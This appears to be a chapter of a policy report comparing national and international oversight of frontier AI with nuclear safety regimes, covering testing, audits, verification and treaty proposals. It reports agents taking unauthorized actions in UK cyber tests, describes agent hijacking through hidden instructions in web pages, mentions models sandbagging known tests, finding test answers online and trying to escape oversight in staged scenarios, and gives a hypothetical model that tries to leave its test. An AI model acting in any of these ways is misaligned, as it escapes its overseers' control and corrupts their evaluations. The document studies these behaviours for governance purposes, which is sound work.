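| EU | Developers of models with systemic risk, wherever they are based | State-of-the-art evaluation, with details in a voluntary code | The AI Office | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
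| China | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | A national standard, mainly on content | The Cyberspace Administration | Correction or suspension of the service |
| California | Large frontier developers | The developer's own published framework | The state receives reports but does not test models | Nothing before release; penalties through the courts |
| US federal government | Nobody by statute; it asks developers to submit models | A classified cyber benchmark and an unpublished framework | Federal agencies | No express power to block, though it reportedly blocks releases |
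| Britain | Nobody | The institute's own tests | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | Nothing |

### Washington's unpublished rules

American federal practice has moved well beyond the written rules. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking some developers to let the government review frontier models for 30 days before release. The order required no licence or permit (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, agencies were to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and use it to determine which models the order covered. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden advised clients that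 the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, that by July the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. ARI goes further than CNBC, describing the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

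CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not release it. It was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and who has been able to read it. If these accounts are right, the United States controls model releases more forcefully than any country except China, but its standard is the least visible. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

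Leading AI companies also promised the government on 29 September that they would work with independent auditors, who would assess whether systems were working as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is a narrow question, since a model can work as intended and still help a customer attack a power grid. The companies also promised to work on preventing their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.

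In December the six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, accepted deadlines. Each is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 each is to set minimum internal standards for technical controls and aim for a first review by an independent committee of its board. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

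### Should the government be able to say no?

Developers disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would make testing by a government centre mandatory before release, but Khan notes that the centre could not block a model. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. The scheme would therefore depend on the centre having enough staff to finish its tests on time. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, following the example of aviation regulation.

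Congress has moved closer to Anthropic's position. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December there were three further proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block models, but would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

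The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Testing before internal use matters because a developer may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. The bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. But most of its provisions would start only after 18 months, a long delay given how fast AI changes.

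Khan warns that Congress could replace state laws with a federal law immediately, before there are agreed methods for the federal tests, particularly those for loss of control. Developers might then face fewer enforceable duties for some years than they do now.

### The nuclear minimum

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires fairly little of governments, so it is a useful minimum for comparison. Four of its requirements have possible counterparts in AI.

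| Element | EU | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety law for advanced models | Yes | In three states | For public services, mainly on content | No |
| Regulator separate from promotion | No | No | No | No regulator for frontier models |
| Operator responsible by law | Yes | In those states | Yes, for public services | Only under general law |
| National report open to foreign questions | No | No | No | No |

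None of the four has a regulator that would clearly meet the nuclear standard of separating regulation from promotion. The AI Office belongs to a Commission that also promotes European AI, and China's internet regulator issued its rules jointly with ministries responsible for developing the industry. Britain's institute is part of the department that promotes the country's technology companies. The American testing centre is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes promotion.

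CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Elected leaders have a legitimate interest in dangerous models, but informal reporting makes it harder to know whether a test result reflects the testers' own judgement, especially when the rules are secret and the president has just announced a pact alongside the companies' chief executives. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar weakness until after Fukushima.

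Governments regulate the nuclear reactors on their own territory, whereas the EU and China regulate AI models offered in their markets, wherever the developer trained them. This gives a large importing region influence over American companies that a nuclear plant's neighbours have never had over its owner. But these rules do not help if a developer keeps a dangerous model for its own use at home, and a small country that threatens to close its market may lose access to the model.

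### Testing together

The closest thing to peer review among governments is a network of AI institutes. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the founders. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs.

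The members compare testing methods and sometimes run tests together. In an exercise led by Singapore, whose results appeared in June 2025, they examined whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in other languages. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both an AI model and people who knew the languages graded the answers.

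The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated grader was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so a government that relied on it could wrongly conclude that a model was safe for its citizens. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, harder tests of the grader's instructions and clearer guidelines for the human graders. No single institute could easily have produced these results. All the founding members except the United States took part.

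The exercise differed from treaty review in almost every respect. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments question one another's oversight but do not test reactors. In this exercise, the institutes tested models without asking whether Kenya had a suitable law or France a suitable regulator, and no country had to accept a recommendation. They also needed no company's permission because the models were already public, so the exercise gives little idea of whether the network could examine an unreleased model on which a company's profits or a government's cyber defences depended.

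American secrecy may make such examinations harder. Conner lists as an open question whether the federal framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose its early access to American models, and foreign testers would have to wait for the public release.

In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the United Nations for a framework convention on AI safety, a type of treaty that usually sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. Such a convention could supply the missing national reports if the countries with the leading developers joined.

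A month later Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a smaller proposal at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he wanted a pilot scheme through which countries and companies could learn from one another's serious incidents. This would probably be easier to start, because governments can share lessons without letting foreigners judge their regulators.

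### A club of AI companies

Nuclear operators began inspecting one another before governments agreed on a safety treaty, so AI companies might also move first. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical guidance and supports safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information is a sensible place to begin, since the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning that might have prevented their accident.

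In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power for the forum and a consortium convened by the US government. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise and resources to address new risks without imposing excessive burdens. They chose two industries in which such groups had been key to improving safety, so their evidence shows what a good industry group can achieve, but not how often industries create one. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, which fits the history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American utilities' group.

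AI companies share a reputation to some extent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A disaster caused by one developer could bring strict rules for all of them. But AI developers compete for customers, which most American utilities in 1979 did not, so a developer may gain business when a rival has a minor accident. Developers therefore probably share a strong motive to prevent catastrophes but only a weak one to prevent the smaller failures that might give warning of them.

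The forum has few of INPO's means of overseeing members. It has announced no site visits or ratings, and frontier developers have no mutual insurer that would charge careless members higher premiums. Site visits would also be harder to arrange than in the nuclear industry, because an engineer from a rival laboratory could learn valuable methods during a short visit. Using permanent staff who do not work for a competitor would reduce that risk, and INPO already relies on such staff for part of each team.

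The companies do have regulators that could back an industry group, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO at Peach Bottom. The European Commission can now fine a developer, and the US government can apparently delay a release. But the forum has no public arrangement like INPO's to ensure that the regulator learns of a member's unreported violations. Without one, a member that ignored the other members could expect them not to tell the regulator.

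### A referee modelled on Wall Street's

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger kind of organization, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that American brokers fund and most must join. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

Under Demis Hassabis's plan, developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release to a US-led standards body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, models would have to pass the tests before being deployed in the United States. The AI companies would fund the body, which could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants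 a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials, and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. At the signing of the September accord, Trump said only that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

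Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former government AI officials, replied in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the choice of institution "was never the hard part". They accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but they worry more about who would pay for it, what it would be allowed to examine and what would happen to its findings. At present, a company grants testers access one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement, and can refuse access to the next model. Under this arrangement, even an independent body could examine only what companies chose to show it.

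They compare the plan's funding to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms selling securities paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, because a bank could choose a more generous agency, while developers would all face the same body. It fits the September accord better, since each company under it hires its own auditor. INPO is also a partial counterexample, because its members pay for it and still accept severe grades.

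Nguyen and colleagues propose letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards. Public-interest institutions would carry out the tests. Any funding agreement would last several years and guarantee access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its access. Certification would cover a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, because the model may change soon after its test and the science of testing is immature. But WANO's reviews of how people ran a plant missed the low sea wall at Fukushima, so an AI body would still need to test the models themselves.

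The reply also raises a problem that utilities never had. A body with early access to every leading American model would be a prime target for spies, and its findings could be military secrets. Nguyen and colleagues want classification rules in place before the first such finding, to keep public ratings, confidential reports to companies and classified details separate. Without these rules, they warn, the body could become a branch of the intelligence services.

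They would reserve seats for allied governments, which would otherwise be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Companies outside the United States may be just as reluctant. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why they would submit to American approval when the only incentive is access to the American market. That access may be enough for a European developer with many American customers, but it is unlikely to persuade a Chinese company that Washington already distrusts. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States.

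## 2025–2026: Whether checking security can be separated from assessing safety

Nuclear inspectors and safety regulators can work separately because they mostly need different evidence. In AI, the same would be true of officials who count chips and officials who judge whether a model is safe. But once both groups want to know what a model can do, they need the same tests.

### Seven things to check

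In the table, a model's "contents" are its weights, training data and training methods. An evaluator can question a model and read its answers without seeing any of these.

| Task | Evidence needed | Must checkers see the contents? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Serial numbers, timed signals, site visits | No | Security |
| Training compute | Power readings, network records, operator's logs | Not for a rough total; partly, to confirm what a run produced | Mainly security |
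| Weight protection | Access records, staff vetting, practice break-ins | No, but they learn how the company guards them | Both |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Answers to expert questions; trials of people working with and without the model | No, but they must run the model, preferably without its safeguards | Both |
| Resistance to misuse | Repeated attempts to get past the safeguards | No, though it helps to know how the safeguards work | Mainly safety |
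| Tendency to act against instructions | Full records of long tasks; staged temptations | Sometimes, to find out why the model misbehaved | Mainly safety |
| Incident reports | Logs, the instructions people gave the model, staff interviews | Often in part | Both |

Protecting model weights serves both international agreements and safety regulation, because a thief might sell a model to a government that an agreement bars from having it, or to a criminal. Safety laws also mention training compute, but mainly to decide which developers they cover.

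### The case for separation

Compute checks are the easiest to separate from safety assessment. An inspector who counts chips and reads power meters does not need to know whether the finished model will write advertisements or design proteins. The company can keep its methods secret, and its government has less reason to fear that the inspectors are spies.

The criteria can also be simple. A chip is in its rack or it is missing, and a training run used more than 10²⁶ operations or it did not. Two governments that distrust each other can still agree on a serial number. They would find it much harder to agree on how much help with a nerve agent is too much. Even the methods for measuring such help are unsettled. The American testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)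 invites comments until February 2027 on a first public draft. ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.)

Hatz found that researchers who study arms control often conclude that governing hardware is more feasible than monitoring what AI systems can do. Some researchers in that review would divide oversight even within one country. Private auditors under public supervision would examine a company's management and security, and a public body would take part directly in the tests most critical to safety.

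### The case against

A test for biological, chemical or cyber capabilities provides evidence on both questions. For example, the company Scale AI developed a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISSI and announced it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

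Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. A government that wanted to know whether a rival had built a forbidden chemistry model would look at that figure. A regulator deciding whether the public should have the model would care more about a weakness the test revealed in the models' safeguards. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway, and the researchers found no sign that it weighed the risk against the benefit.

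Testers can partly separate the two questions by changing the version they test. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that developers often give the American centre models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Those tests indicate what a foreign army or a thief could do with the weights, while tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary customer could get. But the same staff would put the same questions to both versions, so building separate laboratories for two agencies would be wasteful.

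Separation based on compute also misses what makes a model dangerous. Suppose two companies each train a model with 10²⁵ operations, and one uses a large collection of unpublished work on toxic chemicals. The power readings would be the same. In lessons from a 1987 missile treaty, summarised by Hatz, Hickey argues that future verification depends on making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Chips do not help distinguish them, because both can run on the same hardware.

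It can also be hard to work out who intended an attack. When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a foreign network, a state may have ordered the attack, the state may have lost control of the agent, or someone else may have hijacked it. In what NIST calls "agent hijacking", an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other data that the agent reads, causing it to do something its operator did not intend. NIST reports that in one competition, more than 400 participants attempted over 250,000 attacks, and at least one succeeded against each frontier model tested. A government could therefore plausibly blame a hijacker for an attack it had ordered itself. To check that claim, investigators would need the agent's instructions and a full record of what it did, the same records a safety regulator would ask for after an accident.

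### What the renamed institutes dropped and what they tested

Two governments have put security ahead of safety, at least in name. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also have a new team for criminal misuse.

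In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". He said in a statement to the UK Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that experts worried the government was turning from safety towards national security. The article also recalled that Rishi Sunak had promised research on everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks when the institute was founded in 2023.

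Loss of control stayed on the list. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that some future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that other programmes in the department would deal with bias.

The institute's later work supports this. In July 2026 it tested whether frontier models could solve cybersecurity challenges, which is clearly a security question. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards switched off, for two. The institute found no real-world harm. It had set out to measure hacking ability but also learned something about how well developers control their models. An inspectorate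 confined to security would have had to decide whether its mandate allowed it to record that finding.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the statement listed no subjects that the centre would drop. It told the centre to look for hidden weaknesses in models from rival countries and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples did not include models that act against their operators' wishes.

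Seven months later the centre classed them as a security problem. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked for advice on three kinds of risk: attackers may manipulate an agent, somebody may have planted a hidden flaw in it, or a model that nobody has tampered with may still "pursue misaligned objectives". In nuclear terms, the last of these is an accident. The request treated this loss of control as a security matter but excluded comments on people misusing agents for cyberattacks.

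The centre has since evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, as its new mandate suggested it would. But NIST also lists among the centre's work advice on preparing for incidents while developers train and test models. The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, during President Trump's campaign to rename AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost identical to those of June 2025.

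The British institute's new name therefore marked a retreat from work on social harms, but neither country's institute gave up work on accidents. This is decent evidence that people who test models for security end up assessing safety too. It is weaker evidence about an international body. A national institute risks little by assessing both, since it answers to one government and companies already trust it with their models. An inspector from a rival country who was sent to test a model's hacking ability, but also examined the company's methods for controlling the model, might be refused further access.

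### Auditing both at once

In January 2026 a large group of researchers proposed dropping the distinction in outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for private auditors to verify developers' claims about both safety and security. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, unintended model behavior, theft of weights or user data, and social effects such as addiction. The British institute's announcement would exclude some of these social effects, but the other three categories are close to what both institutes test.

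The main argument for combining security checks with safety assessments is that an auditor who looks at one part of a company may draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test, while a weak password lets a thief copy the weights and remove the refusals. Tests of products would also miss models that a company uses only internally. Auditors would therefore examine how the company trains models, allocates its chips and makes safety decisions, and they would interview staff.

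The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Assurance level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company says | Recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
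| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels support separating security checks from safety assessment, perhaps more strongly than their designers intended. A national regulator can do useful work at level 1 or 2, because it can punish a company for lying and return later with more questions. A treaty inspector has to assume that the government may be helping the company lie, and so would need something like level 4, which nobody can yet provide. Even if safety and security need the same evidence, governments could therefore start checking safety properly at home long before they could check each other.

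Brundage and colleagues also assume that the auditors know which company to audit. Their auditors would learn a great deal about a developer that let them in, but nothing about a secret data centre. Someone would still have to look for missing chips, which has little in common with auditing.

### What nuclear officials share

Nuclear safety and safeguards are not completely separate, because they use some of the same documents. An IAEA inspector uses the drawings of a reprocessing plant to see which pipes could carry plutonium out of the building, while a safety engineer uses them to see where liquid could leak or collect in a quantity that starts an accidental chain reaction. The jobs remain distinct because each official has authority to ask different questions. Under the model agreement of 1972, the state gives the agency information about the design features that matter for accounting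 and surveillance. An inspector might notice a dangerous valve on a drawing but has no mandate to look for one.

The agreement also lets a state ask the agency to study designs the state considers especially sensitive on the state's own premises and leave them there. AI inspectors could follow the same practice, but the precautions would have to be far stricter, because anyone who takes a model's weights has a working model, while a plant still has to be built from its drawings.

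Sharing knowledge about safety can be just as delicate. Hatz describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American attempts, some of which failed, to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. For complex techniques, engineers had to work closely together because general advice was not enough, and this risked exposing each side's sensitive information.

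People have suggested adapting techniques such as the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon, for AI. A government can advise a rival to put locks on its bombs without revealing much, but explaining how to build a good lock into a warhead requires discussing the warhead itself. The equivalent in AI might be the difference between advising another country to test whether its models help with chemical weapons and giving it the test questions, the correct answers and the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards.

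Ding's cases suggest that rivals can easily share simple safety advice but not detailed technical help. Cooperation on safety may therefore be harder than people often assume when they reason that nobody wants an accident. Counting chips may require less trust than sharing either kind of help, which is another reason to give that task to an international body first.

### Confirming a result without disclosing the model

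Nuclear engineers have worked on how to confirm a fact about a secret object. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify plutonium from weapons without learning how the weapons worked. The engineers put detectors and a computer behind an "information barrier". The computer processed detailed measurements but displayed only whether the object met agreed criteria, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. The project ended in 2002, and neither country placed material under the system.

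A similar check on an AI model could work like this:

1. The developer computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights.
2. Both sides agree on a test, the settings and a limit for the score.
3. The developer loads the model onto a sealed computer. This could be a machine at a neutral site with no outside connection, or a secure enclave, a protected area that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner and signs a record of the program it ran.
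4. The computer runs the test and releases the hash, the name of the test and one word, "above" or "below".
5. Inspectors later check whether the model on a company's chips has the same hash.

Brundage and colleagues also list simpler methods. A few members of an audit team could read secret material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records too sensitive to share, but both sides would have to trust it. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a calculation's result without revealing its inputs, could in principle remove the need for a trusted machine, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. CAISSI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it.

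A one-word answer discloses very little, provided that inspectors cannot keep asking. Suppose a score is a whole number from 0 to 100, so it has 101 possible values. An inspector who may choose a new limit each time can halve the range with every answer:

2⁷ = 128, which is more than 101

Seven answers are therefore enough to find the exact score. An agreement would have to fix the limits in advance and ration the tests.

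The more serious weakness is that the score may be wrong. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test and reverse the training afterwards. A score can also overstate a model's ability. When staff at NIST read the records of 40 cybersecurity tasks, they identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. A sealed computer with no internet connection would prevent that particular short cut, but an information barrier would hide the records that the staff used to find it.

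### One test result under three designs

Imagine that a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations under an agreement that limits training runs to 10²⁶. Governments consider a model dangerous if it gets more than 65 per cent on a chemistry test of 600 questions with its safeguards off. National testers find three things:

- With the safeguards off, the model answers 408 questions correctly, or 68 per cent.
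- With them on, it refuses most of the questions and gets 102 right, or 17 per cent.
- During some longer tasks, it twice tries to reach computers outside the test.

Under **full separation**, the international body checks the chips and the compute, and the national regulator keeps the test results. The inspectors correctly report that the training run was less than a third of the permitted size, but they don't know that the model is over the chemistry limit or that it tried to get out of the test. A rival learns only the size of a data centre and perhaps how long it was busy. The home regulator may order the company to guard the weights closely, but other governments cannot find out whether it did. They could insist on a lower compute limit to catch models like this one, but that would also catch a great many harmless ones.

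**One joint body** would run the tests itself and see everything. Its staff could ask why the model had tried to reach other computers, and compare its abilities with the compute that went into it. But they would also have access to the most dangerous version of the model. The list of 408 correct answers would roughly show what the model could contribute to a weapons programme, and people from several rival governments would have read it. The questions might also leak. FedScoop reports that Scale kept DualChem's data private because models already exposed to a test's questions can do misleadingly well on it.

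The joint body might not see every model, since a state that wanted one for its own weapons programme would be unlikely to submit it. Companies might also become less candid. A developer that reports odd incidents to its own regulator can expect to be asked to fix the problem, but if the report could also lead to an accusation that its country had broken a treaty, the developer's lawyers would want to review it first.

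In the remaining design, **national testing with limited confirmation**, the home government tests the model and a sealed computer sends the international body the hash and the word "above". Inspectors now know that the weights need guarding, and can ask for proof of that. They do not learn how close the result was. With 600 questions, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

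The model's true success rate could plausibly be from 64 to 72 per cent, so it might be just under the limit. The inspectors also learn about the safeguards and the two attempts to leave the test only if the governments agreed beforehand to report them.

The leak is small but can do harm, because any spy who sees "above" learns which company's weights are worth stealing. The confirmation also depends on the home government having tested its real model. A dishonest government could submit a weaker model and run the better one elsewhere. Inspectors would catch this only by checking the hashes of models on randomly chosen chips, so the design also needs the compute checks to work. Other governments would also have to know what was in the test, since a pass under secret rules like Washington's would not reassure Beijing.

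Limited confirmation looks the most promising of the three for dangers that experts can turn into a fixed set of questions, as they can with much of chemistry. It is poorly suited to loss of control. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that many of the most worrying findings come from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model a goal and then threaten to shut it down or offer it a chance to escape oversight. The results depend heavily on how they design the scenario. The British institute found the 19 unsanctioned actions while testing for something else, and a sealed computer programmed to report only the hacking scores would have left them out.

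## 2025–2026: Proposals that confine an international AI body to security

Most people who designed an international AI body in 2025 and 2026 wanted to keep its role narrow, but they disagreed about what to leave out. Nuclear safeguards are narrow because they leave accidents to national regulators. Of the four detailed proposals below, only a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes close to that division of work. The other three make safety assessment at least partly international.

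### Chips in exchange for regulation

The most elaborate proposal would use the supply of chips to make countries regulate AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper released in July 2025, described four institutions that would support one another:

- National regulators would learn of frontier training runs in advance. In time they might require approval before training and again before release.
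- An International AI Agency would write common standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help to spread the benefits of AI. Inspections of data centres would come last, and might cover only randomly chosen chips.
- Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
- The United States, its allies and leading companies would build a joint frontier project, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Allies would share the cost and get access, but Washington would probably make the main decisions.

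The chip agreement copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that makes nuclear exports depend on IAEA safeguards. It would affect few buyers, since it would cover roughly one in 400,000 of all chips made. A register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A country that lost access could regain it by returning to compliance.

By itself, the chip agreement would be a security measure, because a customs officer would only need to check whether the buyer's country was on the approved list. But a country would get on the list partly by testing and protecting its models to the agency's standards. This departs from the nuclear model, arguably for the better, because the NPT never made the sale of a reactor depend on whether the buyer had a competent safety regulator. Belfield calls the agency's standards "safeguards" and describes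 the IAEA as monitoring the safety of power plants, which it has no general authority to do.

The threat to withhold chips is credible if countries need a constant supply of new ones. Belfield argues that they do, because each generation soon falls behind and stockpiles lose their value. This is persuasive in the case of a country that wants to lead in AI, but a country that wants one dangerous ability could wait for better training methods and then manage with its old chips. Belfield accepts that big advances in algorithms or in training across many sites would weaken the case for the whole scheme.

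China would probably not join. Belfield cites general hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. An agency of American allies could still stop its members from undercutting one another's rules and discourage other countries from becoming "compute havens", where companies train models without oversight. But it could not verify anything inside China, whose AI programme most worries its members.

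### A pause that depends on tests

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals before making their own. The training thresholds in those proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some proposals had a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train a model. One of these would also have banned every run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, even in that laboratory.

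Their own "conditional" treaty has one threshold, no exemption for an international laboratory, and no automatic ban. Public AI safety institutes would set the threshold and audit every civilian or military model above it during development. The auditors would examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could check how the developer secured its systems and managed risk. If the institutes judged a model's risk of misuse or loss of control unacceptable, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

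The treaty would divide the work much as the nuclear field does. National institutes would do most of the testing, while an international body might inspect data centres, mainly to reduce suspicion between states. But governments would owe other countries a legal duty to pause, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety lets a government with a dangerous reactor take energy needs into account when it sets the closing date.

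The treaty would require the United States and China to trust each other's tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to recognise one another's results. China, for example, would have to accept an American finding that an American model was safe. The United States would also have to decide which Chinese institute to believe, since China had no official national institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five organisations that did parts of the work of one.

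### A ban instead of an assessment

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement that mostly avoids this problem. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and stop research towards superintelligence. Tracking chips and checking how they are used would verify compliance with the limits.

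Inspectors would not have to judge whether a very large model was safe, because training one would be illegal. The American consultants of 1946 reasoned the same way about enrichment plants. The institute's draft is therefore the closest of the four to security verification, though much of its purpose is to prevent an accident.

To get the simpler test, the two leading countries would have to give up the next generation of a technology on which their companies are spending enormous sums. The research ban would also be much harder to check than the limits on training, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's notes.

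### A body for catastrophes only

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer limits the organisation's subject matter rather than its functions. It would deal with catastrophic misuse or failure of the most advanced AI and leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, on which countries are unlikely to agree. The European Union would launch it, and companies, researchers and civil society would help govern it alongside states. It would have two crisis units that could meet within hours.

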